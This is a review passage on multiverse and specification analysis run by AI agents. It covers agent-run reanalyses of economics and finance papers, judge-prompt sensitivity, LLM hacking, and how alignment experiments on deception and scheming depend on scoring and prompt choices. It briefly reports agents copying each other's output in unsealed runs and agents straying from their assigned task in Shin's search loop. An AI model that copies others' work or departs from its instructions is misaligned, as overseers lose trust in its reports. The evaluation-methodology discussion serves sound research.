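For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 specifications at a cost of about $100, and 4,392 passed the review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, or from strong evidence of a negative effect to clear evidence of a positive one. The middle 95% of the effect sizes covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single specification, so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error for this question.

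Miao and colleagues then computed m-values for 897 specifications from the 42 human teams with strong views on immigration. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected from random draws. Among significant results, 40% of the human teams' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The researchers see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

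The excess in the tails may come from mistakes and methods the agents didn't use as much as from selection. Only the agents' specifications had to pass a review before they entered the comparison. One human analysis had a Z-statistic of −12.2, which can result from treating tens of thousands of respondents as independent when the immigration figures vary only between countries and years. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never tried. The teams also reported 21 specifications each on average, so they were generally not presenting a single hand-picked result.

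### Weak points of the m-value

The m-value is only as good as Π, which somebody has to choose. In the immigration example, one third of the agents were against immigration, one third in favour and one third neutral, and all had instructions to vary seven kinds of choice in every round. Different personas or instructions would have produced a different distribution and different m-values. Near-duplicates also distort the distribution, just as they distort a median.

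Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and tested part of it by rebuilding the distribution with Codex. The two versions ranked the human results very similarly (correlation 0.93), and for 93% of the results they agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05. The correlation is the stronger evidence, because two versions that each put a random 13.5% of the results below 0.05 would still agree about 77% of the time. Replacing the model tests only one of the choices behind the distribution, and the personas may matter more.

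The number of specifications makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the estimated m-value is 0.05, with a share *p* = 0.025 of the specifications in the relevant tail. If all 4,392 specifications were independent, the standard error of the m-value would be 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/4,392), or about 0.005. But an agent builds each round on its earlier ones, so its specifications resemble each other. In the extreme case where each of the 60 runs counts as one observation, the standard error is about 0.04, and the m-value could easily be 0.01 or 0.12. Miao and colleagues account for this by resampling whole runs to compute uncertainty intervals. The human results have a similar problem, since one team with an unusual method can put many specifications in the tail.

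It is also uncertain which analyses belong in the set. The human reviewers agreed only weakly about which analyses had major errors, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer reached the same verdict as the human majority on 28 of 40 analyses. A stricter panel might have removed many of the specifications at the extremes, making the remaining extreme results look rarer.

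Even with a perfect Π, an unusual analysis may be the best one. If the agents choose at random at six forks with two options each, only 1 in 64 specifications takes the better option every time. If that specification also gives the largest estimate, its m-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, and a reader who treats small m-values as a sign of selective reporting will distrust the only correct analysis. Conversely, an estimate based on a mistake that most agents make will have a large m-value. The m-value can help readers decide which results need a better justification, but it isn't a substitute for one.

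It would also be easy to exploit. Someone who can compute the distribution for $100 can do so before publishing, then report the most favourable result with an m-value above 0.05.

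## Having AI agents list and run every specification

When researchers let AI agents analyse data freely and log what they try, as Miao et al. and Bertran et al. did, the agents' habits determine which specifications enter the set. Researchers can instead have agents list the forks once, screen the options, and fix the set before computing any estimates. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao first let agents analyse data freely, then built a system that fixes the set in advance.

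### 150 agents and six hypotheses

The free trial copied the finance study by Menkveld and colleagues, with 150 Claude Code agents in place of the 164 human teams. Each agent tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024, such as whether trading volume had changed. The trial cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. Each agent worked in a sealed environment because agents in earlier, unsealed runs had found and copied each other's output.

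The agents disagreed, often because of a single fork. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. This fork accounted for 95% of the variance in the volume results, and every volume estimate was statistically significant. The two groups had estimated different quantities, because dollar volume can grow while fewer shares change hands if the share price rises.

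Gao and Xiao then tested whether the agents would come to agree. First, two AI reviewers criticised each report and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Next, the agents read the five top-rated reports. The spread then fell by 80–99% within the types of measure on which agents converged, apparently because they imitated what they had read. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason. Agreement among agents that have read each other's reports is therefore poor evidence that their method is right.

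Agents can also agree because they share a habit. When 35 OpenAI agents repeated the first stage, 34 of them counted shares, and the range covering the middle half of the volume estimates shrank from 10.7 to 1.7 percentage points. Someone who ran only these agents would hardly have noticed that the answer depended on the measure. None of the 150 Claude agents calculated relative changes the way 58% of the human teams did, though the wording of the instructions may have steered them away from that method.

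### Separate agents for listing, judging and checking

The 150 agents spent much of their effort rediscovering the same forks, so the second system lists them only once. It starts from a published paper with its data and code, and it gives each of eight agents one job:

1. The first agent records the paper's main claim and the estimate behind it, and a person checks this record.
2. The second reproduces the published estimate. If it fails, the run stops.
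3. The third lists every fork and option. Its instructions forbid it to judge validity and tell it to include options it suspects are wrong. It has to tie each option to a named variable or file.
4. The fourth rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using the three criteria of Simonsohn and colleagues, and holds the paper's own choices to the same standard. It picks four to eight forks to combine, fixes the others at one option each, and chooses the method for calculating p-values.
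5. The fifth writes and runs a script for the whole set, usually 100 to 250 specifications. If a combination is impossible, it has to record a failure and may not substitute something similar.
6. The sixth checks the script against the list and recomputes three random estimates. It may not edit the code, but it can block the results until the fifth agent fixes any serious error.
7. The seventh looks up what the authors wrote about the most influential forks and tests their claims on the data.
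8. The eighth writes the report with a script that computes every number.

If one agent both listed and judged the options, it could leave out those it expected to reject, and nobody would notice. The judging agent also rules before any alternative estimates exist, when it knows only the published result and its reproduction. But it still knows which finding its rulings could threaten, and it is instructed to "be adversarial", so its mistakes may tend towards severity.

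Across ten papers, the code review found five errors serious enough to block the results and 41 other major problems. Some of these would have produced plausible numbers. For example, one agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and another had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, that was contaminated by the real effect.

### Ten published papers

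Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal, which they keep anonymous. They did not draw the ten as one random sample, so the results do not show how robust the journal's papers are in general. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The final sets produced 1,755 estimates. The median cost per paper was $56, and the median agent time was 3.2 hours.

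A specification supports the published conclusion if its estimate has the same sign as the published estimate and a p-value below .05 under the judging agent's chosen method. The *survival rate* is the share of specifications that support it. An OpenAI model also repeated the whole process on all ten papers, starting with its own list of forks and without access to the first results.

| Paper | Published sign, Claude run | Survival rate, Claude run | Survival rate, OpenAI run |
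|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D (first outcome) | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | Not tested |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% |

Published signs held up much better than statistical significance. In six papers, at least 93% of the estimates had the published sign, while the highest survival rate was 78%. Gao and Xiao describe support for the published conclusions as ranging from unanimous to zero, but "unanimous" applies only to the sign of the estimates.

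By their count, the two runs reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. The survival rates agreed much less. Of the nine papers with a rate from both runs, D, J and A had the highest rates in the Claude run but rates of zero in the OpenAI run. A survival rate from a single run therefore depends heavily on how the agent judged the options.

In Paper C, one ruling by the judging agent raised the p-value of the published specification from below .001 to .150. The treatment applied to whole regions, while the data described smaller units within them. Units in the same region share local conditions, so counting them as independent exaggerates the evidence. The agent therefore rated the paper's method of calculating its headline p-value invalid and required methods that account for the regional grouping. Only 6 of 176 specifications survived, but 95% of the estimates had the published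 sign, and the median was about 1.2 times the published estimate.

This ruling follows standard statistical advice, and the OpenAI model made it too. But a single correction, applied to every specification, caused most of the failures, so the 3% survival rate does not mean that the result depended on many arbitrary choices. The rate combines the results of a multiverse analysis and an ordinary methods review, and a reader needs to see the two separately.

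The system can also check claims about robustness. Five of the ten papers made a specific robustness claim that their own data did not support. One paper said that grouping the data at the level of the treatment did not change the results, but when the agents did this, every headline specification lost significance.

Other rulings were more debatable. In paper H, treatment was randomly assigned, so the Claude agent chose a test that repeats the random assignment many times. No specification survived it. The OpenAI model chose the resampling method that paper H had used, and 38% of specifications survived. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, agreed with the choice of resampling. On papers A and D, GPT-6 Astra refused to approve any available method for the headline p-value.

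Paper A also shows that fixing the analysis in advance is harder than it sounds. All 216 estimates were positive, and a joint test on their median, which compared the real date of a policy change with placebo dates, gave a p-value of .035. However, the placebo dates had been moved further from the real date during code review because the original ones were too close. With the original dates, the result was not significant (p = .09). The reason for the change was sound, but the review took place after the script had produced estimates, so the final test was not the one fixed in advance.

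The runs disagreed on paper I because the Claude run adjusted every specification for a trend that had begun before the treatment, while the OpenAI model never listed this adjustment. The OpenAI model's survival rate was 46%, compared with 10% in the Claude run. Paper J had a survival rate of 47% in the Claude run, but 90 of the 91 surviving specifications also found an apparent effect before the treatment. Whatever caused that false effect probably also distorted the main estimates, a problem that survival rates can't detect.

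### A whole literature at once

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) extended the method to 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments. Natural experiments are events, such as a change in short-selling rules, that researchers use to estimate causal effects without running their own experiments.

Agents that rebuilt a paper's data were not allowed to regress any outcome on the treatment, which kept them from adjusting the data to reproduce the published result. Agents that investigated a failed reproduction had to write down each suspected error before calculating how much it mattered. No agent could read a critique, comment or replication of its paper, and each paper had a list of 6 to 49 forbidden sources. The models could still have drawn on their training data, which probably included most of the papers and some of the critiques.

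Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. The agents reproduced 42% of those papers' main estimates. On average, 68% of a paper's specifications had the published sign, and 25% also had a p-value below .10. For 23% of the papers, no specification met both conditions. If there were no effect and the tests were accurate, about 5% of specifications would meet both on average, so 25% is well above chance. The 16 papers that reported no effect averaged 7%.

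A low share of supporting specifications does not show that a claim is false. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers. They reproduced 83% of the estimates when they had these materials and 39% when they did not, so many of the failures may be due to imperfectly rebuilt data. The average share was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the rest.

In 259 papers, the judging agent excluded at least one of the original authors' choices, either by rating it invalid or by fixing the fork at another option. When Gao and Xiao ran a companion set with those choices restored, average support rose only from 23% to 26%, so the exclusions did not cause most of the low scores.

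However, the companion set kept the judging agent's method for calculating p-values, the ruling that caused most of the problems in the ten-paper study. The method's effect is easier to see in the 114 claims that the agents had reproduced and whose original specification they could identify. All of these were significant at the 10% level under the original papers' methods, and 81% were under the judging agent's method. Support fell to 64% when one choice in the specification changed and to 47% when three or more did. For these claims, the new method accounted for most of the first 19-point drop in support, and changes to the specification removed another 34 points. Conventional robustness checks change one choice at a time, so they tend to make a result look more robust than the full set does.

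A single fork decided the result for 16% of the claims, meaning that at least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option and at most 10% did under another. Where any fork made a difference, the definition of the outcome most often had the largest effect. The papers did not mention 42% of the choices that an agent considered most threatening to their claims.

Gao and Xiao ran each paper only once, with one judging agent. The differences between the two runs in the ten-paper study suggest that another run could give very different scores for individual papers. The averages should be steadier, unless the judging agents share a tendency to score too harshly or too leniently.

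### Forks missing from the list

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) worked in the opposite direction, using language models to extract the forks from the code of finished analyses instead of listing them in advance. It covered 223 analyses of the red-card data, 204 by the agents of Bertran and colleagues and 19 by human teams. A model classified two options as separate choices, not as alternatives at the same fork, if it judged that one competent analyst could do both in a single script. This produced 317 forks with 777 options.

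Bertran and colleagues had earlier sorted the agents' decisions using a codebook of fixed categories, but about a third of 1,120 decisions fitted none of them. Balaji and colleagues compared their forks with that codebook and found that 60% of the most common decision points were missing from it. Some of these came up in more than half of the analyses. A fixed list can therefore miss common choices as well as unusual ones.

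Reading the analysts' reports would not have filled the gap, because the models could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code from the text alone. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), for example, agents tried to reproduce a published analysis of the immigration data, but the original paper and its supplement omitted four choices, such as how to treat the code for people who had not stated their income. The agents made these choices differently from run to run, and their samples varied by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome.

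ForkSCOPE does not produce a definitive list either. Repeated runs on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks. The runs differed mostly in rare forks, and all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one run reappeared in a second. Even a good list explains only part of the variation in results. A model based on 36 forks predicted 29% of the variance in the verdicts of analyses it had not seen, and 8% of the variance in their effect estimates.

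Balaji and colleagues also built a viewer for inspecting the forks. It shows which forks matter most but hides whether each option raises or lowers the estimate, so a reviewer has to judge the options without knowing which result each one supports.

### Searching freely and testing afterwards

When the aim is to invent a better method, nobody can list all the candidates beforehand. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) lets an agent search freely and then tests the best-scoring method on new data. The agent may edit only one script and may not change the data or the program that scores each attempt. A log records every attempt, including the failures.

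Shin's agents had to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. The agents made 661 attempts across three separate searches, and the winning methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than the average's. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches, so the agents could not have used them. On these data, the first two methods had errors 5% and 19% smaller than the average's, while the third method's errors were 9% larger. With only 36 quarters of new data, neither improvement was statistically significant.

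The log also showed that the agents strayed from their task, which a reader could not tell from the final score alone. Shin had asked them to tune one method and not combine it with others, but the instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. The most successful search ended with a different method, which ranked the forecasters and corrected for recent errors.

The approach works best when there is an objective score. Economic growth forecasts, for example, can eventually be checked against actual growth, but a researcher studying whether a treatment works never observes the true effect. An agent that scored its attempts by their p-values would be p-hacking, even if it recorded every attempt. A test on new data would still expose most chance findings, but not an error repeated in both datasets. The model may also have been trained on the supposedly new data.

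### What "exhaustive" means

An exhaustive multiverse analysis covers every combination of options, but only for the forks on a list, and often for only some of those. In the finance study, the median paper had 26 forks. With two options each, these would give 2²⁶, or about 67 million, specifications. The median set contained 192 specifications and varied six forks. The judging agent fixed each of the other forks at one option, so the results could not show whether those forks mattered. In 40 papers, it fixed a fork at an option it had rated invalid, usually the one the paper had used.

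No list includes every defensible analysis, and giving agents separate jobs does not solve this. In the ten-paper study, the agent that listed the forks and the agent that judged them both ran on Claude Opus 5. Because they had separate instructions, neither agent approved its own work, but both had the same training. If the model tends to overlook a method, the first agent may not list it and the second may not notice that it is missing.

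Adding models from other companies helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

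If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine judges are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.3. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These studies measured answers and judgements, not lists of forks, but models that make the same mistakes probably also overlook some of the same methods.

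Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models. People who know the field should also add to the list. If researchers publish the full list, including the forks they held fixed, a critic who finds a missing fork can add it and rerun the analysis, probably for less than $100.

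## Which choices an alignment experiment leaves open

Most of the analyses described so far began with an existing dataset. In an alignment experiment, researchers usually make their own data by running a language model and recording its replies. They therefore have choices to make both in producing the replies and in scoring them. They can also get more data within minutes by changing the prompt.

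Suppose a team wants to know whether training a model to sell products makes it more likely to deceive users. The team writes scenarios in which a lie would help close a sale, collects the model's replies before and after training, and has a *judge model* (a language model that scores another model's outputs) rate each reply for deception. The team may also use a *scaffold*, a program wrapped around the model that can give it tools, split up its task or return its answers for revision.

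### Three levels of cost

| Fork | Two options for the sales experiment | What another option requires |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | A judge from one company or from another | Rescoring |
| Judge prompt | One overall verdict, or a verdict on each claim in the reply | Rescoring |
| Threshold | Count a reply as deceptive from 50 points out of 100, or from 70 | Rescoring |
| Refusals and unreadable replies | Count them as honest, or drop them | Rescoring |
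| Scenario set | Car sales only, or car sales and insurance | New outputs |
| Prompt wording | "Try to close the sale" or "Help the customer decide" | New outputs |
| Answer format | Choose reply A or B, or write a reply | New outputs |
| Sampling settings | One reply with as little randomness as possible, or ten varied ones | New outputs |
| Scaffold | A single reply, or an agent that can look up the product | New outputs |
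| Model version | This year's release or last year's | New outputs, and here new training too |
| Training recipe | One pass through the sales data, or three | New training |
| Training seed | Different random numbers, which set such things as the order of the data | New training |

Rescoring stored replies takes very little compute. A new threshold needs no model calls, and a new judge prompt needs one short call per reply. Generating new outputs takes more compute, especially for agents that take many steps, but usually still not much. Retraining the model often takes the most. Some forks can fall into two levels. For example, removing scenarios requires only a new calculation, while adding them requires new replies.

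Some choices are much easier to vary than others, which can make a multiverse look more thorough than it is. With two judge models, three judge prompts, two thresholds and two rules for refusals, the team gets 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications from one set of replies. Three prompt wordings, two answer formats and two scaffolds raise the total to 288, and three training recipes raise it to 864. But those 864 specifications involve only three trained models, so varying the scoring won't reveal whether the result depends on a lucky training run.

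The random seed differs from the other choices because nobody has a methodological reason to prefer one seed to another. Running several seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance.

### When a new prompt asks a new question

Steegen and colleagues changed an exclusion rule in the fertility study without changing the women's answers, but when the sales team rewords a scenario, the model writes new replies. The deception rate may then change for any of three reasons. The replies may differ by chance, as they might if the team reran the old prompt. The new wording may make the same behaviour more or less common. Or it may change what the team is measuring. For example, adding "You will be replaced if you miss your target" changes the estimand to deception under threat.

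Repeating the original prompt shows how much the replies differ by chance. Repetition can't separate the other two explanations, so the team has to decide which prompts test the stated question, preferably before seeing the replies. Del Giudice and Gangestad's distinction between equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain options applies here too.

The team also has to decide whether its question is about one prompt or many. If it wants to know how often the model would deceive ordinary customers, the wordings are a sample of what customers might say, and the average deception rate across them is the estimate. If it wants to know whether any ordinary wording leads to deception, the highest rate matters more. The team could use the same specification curve for either question, but the median would be a poor answer to the second.

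### Safety scores under four conditions

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used both preregistration and specification curves to study how scaffolds affect safety scores. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

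Each model answered each question directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasoned in steps and could use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into parts, answered each separately and combined the answers.

Gringras put 2,617 questions to each of six models under four conditions, collected 62,808 replies and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. The excluded replies included 2,000 that were meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. An experimenter who doesn't check the model version can therefore use the wrong one by accident.

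ReAct and the critic each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Part of that drop probably came from a change in answer format. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options rarely reached the calls that answered the parts. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. An experimenter who intends to change only the scaffold may therefore also change the question.

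The pooled figures also hid opposite effects on individual models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Multiple choice or free answers

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The table shows the share of answers that were safe or, for the two knowledge tests used as controls, correct.

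| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The question format shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on facts about AI, which had only ten questions. It also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple-choice form (57.1%) and Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form (75.0%).

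These differences do not show that the models behaved more safely in one format. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the scoring method changed along with the format. The scores can also be fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0% on BBQ, which made the format difference 16.2 points. The open-ended score was the same in both versions, so only the multiple-choice score had changed.

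### What the preregistration did not settle

Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main statistical model and a list of 29 forks before collecting the data. The registered sycophancy questions turned out not to test sycophancy, because they asked for facts about AI systems, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. Gringras kept them as a control and added real sycophancy questions in an addendum.

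Gringras also replaced the main statistical model because the registered one failed to converge, meaning the software could not reach a solution. The sixth AI model, Mistral Large 2, was added later. The separate registration for a follow-up experiment called for new questions, but all 600 questions used were already in the main dataset. Gringras disclosed these changes, and the registrations let readers check them.

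Gringras also cut the specification curve from a planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, roughly, to a primary curve of 18 and an exploratory curve of 384. The primary curve combined three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers. All 18 specifications showed a significant drop in safety under map-reduce, so that finding doesn't depend on any of these three choices, though it could still depend on the other choices on the list.

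Gringras first calculated the primary curve's standard errors as if all the replies were independent, then allowed for the same question appearing under every condition. Across the three scaffolds, the correction made 13 of the 54 results newly significant and none newly nonsignificant. In the management papers that Gao and Xiao examined, correcting for grouped data often weakened the evidence. Here it strengthened the evidence, probably because comparing answers to the same question removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty.

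### How a small decrease became a 74% improvement

The exploratory curve seems to contradict the main result for the critic. The pooled effect was a decrease of 0.8 points, yet 74.2% of the 384 specifications showed a significant improvement in safety. Gringras attributes the contrast to the choice of specification but doesn't say which choices caused it or list the 384 specifications. The benchmark results suggest an explanation.

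| Benchmark | Effect of the critic in points | Approximate replies per condition |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −7.55 | 4,800 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.13 | 4,902 |
| Sycophancy | +2.06 | 2,500 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −0.48 | 3,000 |

Weighting each effect by its number of replies gives

(−7.55 × 4,800 + 4.13 × 4,902 + 2.06 × 2,500 − 0.48 × 3,000) / 15,202 ≈ −0.8,

which matches the published figure. The small decrease is therefore the sum of a large loss on BBQ and gains on two other benchmarks. Without BBQ, the same calculation gives an improvement of 2.3 points.

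A specification can change the sign of the pooled effect without dropping BBQ, by using only its ambiguous questions. These are half of the BBQ questions, and the right answer to them is that the passage doesn't give enough information. The critic raised accuracy on them from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the other half, where the passage contains the answer, fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. One of the 29 registered forks was whether to use all the BBQ questions or only the ambiguous ones. With only the ambiguous ones, the pooled effect becomes an improvement of about 2.2 points, which would probably be significant with so many replies.

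This fork could explain much of the 74.2%, but probably not all of it. If half of the 384 specifications used only the ambiguous questions, they would account for at most 192 of the 285 significant improvements. The exploratory curve left out one of the six models, which could have moved the estimates further. The curve also can't contain every combination of its nine forks, because even two options per fork would give 2⁹ = 512 specifications. The percentage therefore depends partly on which combinations Gringras left out.

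Neither number is a good summary of what the critic does. Whether it improves safety depends on how much weight a reader gives to bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, and on whether "the passage does not say" is a safe answer when the passage contains the answer. These choices define different estimands, and adding more specifications doesn't settle which one matters. A separate curve for each benchmark would have shown the disagreement more clearly.

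### Twelve ways to instruct a judge

Scoring choices are easy to vary, and they can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected replies from six models to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies with 12 different prompts. The prompts varied in whether they asked for a check of each claim or one overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, all with the same definition of harm.

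For DeepSeek V3, the share of replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of nearly 100 out of the same 400 replies. Rewording alone, with the same structure and persona, changed the share by up to 20.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the full range was only 3.2% to 5.2%.

Most of the variation seems to come from requests for copyrighted text. These made up a quarter of the set, and the share judged harmful varied by 39.6 points between judge prompts, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. Averaged over the six models, the overall harmful share varied by about 12 points, and copyright requests can account for about 10 of them. The judge prompts disagreed mainly about a kind of harm that is open to interpretation, so the 24-point range for DeepSeek V3 does not mean that judges are equally unreliable about weapons.

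Strict judging raised some models' scores more than others, which changed the comparisons between them. DeepSeek V3 was about 10 points worse than GPT-4.1 under one prompt and about 32 points worse under another. It had the highest harmful share under all 12 prompts, but some models in the middle of the ranking changed places.

Zhang had no human labels for the replies, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. The prompts may be equally defensible, or some may be too strict or too lenient. Having people label a sample of the disputed replies would help show which is true, and a team could do this without knowing which model wrote each reply.

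Other scoring choices can be just as important. Gringras found that using keywords to detect refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, because the keyword method mistook long explanations for partial compliance. In the earlier version of the paper, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the multiple-choice tests by 7.0 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.1 if they were dropped. Both options are defensible, because the first measures how the whole system performs and the second measures how the model answers when its answers are readable.

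Some differences come from errors. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two scaffolds, mostly because the scoring program counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the replies next to their scores.

### How much changes when nothing changes

Some disagreement between judge set-ups is noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured this noise on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge decides which of two models gave the better answer. Arena-Hard tests answer quality rather than safety, but alignment experiments often use the same kind of judge. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. Yorke ran the default set three times and each of the others twice, with the randomness setting at zero.

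The three default runs gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome between two runs, such as a win in one and a tie in the other. These changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

Yorke estimated the effect of new instructions by taking the share of outcomes that differed from the default and subtracting the average disagreement between repeated runs with the same instructions. When the new instructions put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default. Repeated runs disagreed on 21.2% of outcomes under the default and 19.3% under the new instructions, so the excess was 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2, or about 6.7 points. The overall score barely changed. When the instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning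 and dropped several other steps, the excess was 28.2 points and the score fell by 4.1.

The judge that gave no reasoning was also more consistent, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing between runs. But it called far more ties (43.5%, compared with 18.5% under the default), so its consistency is not evidence that it was more accurate.

In the sales experiment, the overall deception rate could therefore be stable even if many individual verdicts were not. This may not matter to a team that reports only the rate, but a team that picks out "deceptive" replies to study or to train on should judge them more than once. Any team that includes new judge runs in a multiverse also needs a few unchanged reruns, or it will mistake some of the noise for the effect of a fork.

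### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when researchers use a language model's labels to test a hypothesis. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as deciding which political ideology a text expresses. They used 18 models and several prompts to produce 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with them. They call it *LLM hacking* when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. Unlike p-hacking, LLM hacking involves choices in producing the data, so a study can suffer from both.

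Their definitions separate accidental errors from manipulation. Let θ\* be the correct conclusion, Φ the set of reasonable configurations, and θ̂(φ) the conclusion under configuration φ. The *risk* is the probability that θ̂(φ) ≠ θ\* when a researcher picks φ at random from Φ. A particular wrong conclusion is *feasible* if at least one φ in Φ produces it.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion with the best models | 31% |
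| Risk with small models | 50% |
| Hypotheses with no true effect for which a false positive was feasible | 94.4% |
| True effects that a researcher could hide | 98.1% |
| True effects that a researcher could reverse, with significance | 68.3% |

An honest researcher with a good model drew the wrong conclusion about a third of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by reporting one that didn't exist. The error rate was highest for results near the threshold of significance, where it approached 70%. A dishonest researcher could nearly always find a configuration that gave a false positive.

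A conclusion counts as correct here if the human labels supported it. Human labels also contain mistakes, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may do better, since Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models had a lower risk, but even highly accurate models still had some risk.

Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. This need not conflict with Zhang's results, because a prompt can change a conclusion even if no kind of prompt is safer in general. A paraphrase that produces a false positive for one hypothesis may be harmless for the next, so careful prompt writing is weak protection against wrong conclusions.

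Human labels helped more. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but increased the share of true effects that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the configuration and reporting every configuration tried.

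### Scheming, deception and emergent misalignment

Few, if any, published studies have run a full multiverse on the results that worry alignment researchers most. These include scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Gringras did not test whether evaluations of scheming depend on the answer format, but warns that they rely on the assumption that it makes no difference. The closest work on training choices that Gringras cites is by Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, who varied the design of machine-learning models and found that measured fairness changed substantially.

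There are reasons to expect results about scheming to be fragile too, although the findings on bias and sycophancy do not show that they are equally fragile. Scheming is often rare in tests, so judging errors can greatly distort its measured rate. If a model schemes in 2 of 500 replies and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, the count rises from 2 to about 7. Researchers also tend to write elaborate scenarios, and small changes can alter the model's apparent motive or make it more obvious that the situation is a test. Two scenarios that look like rewordings of each other may therefore have different estimands.

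For emergent misalignment, the training recipe and seed are central to the claim, and they are also the choices that take the most compute to vary. Anyone with the stored replies could test a published result against a dozen judge prompts in an afternoon, but testing whether it depends on the number of training passes or the mix of training data requires retraining the model.

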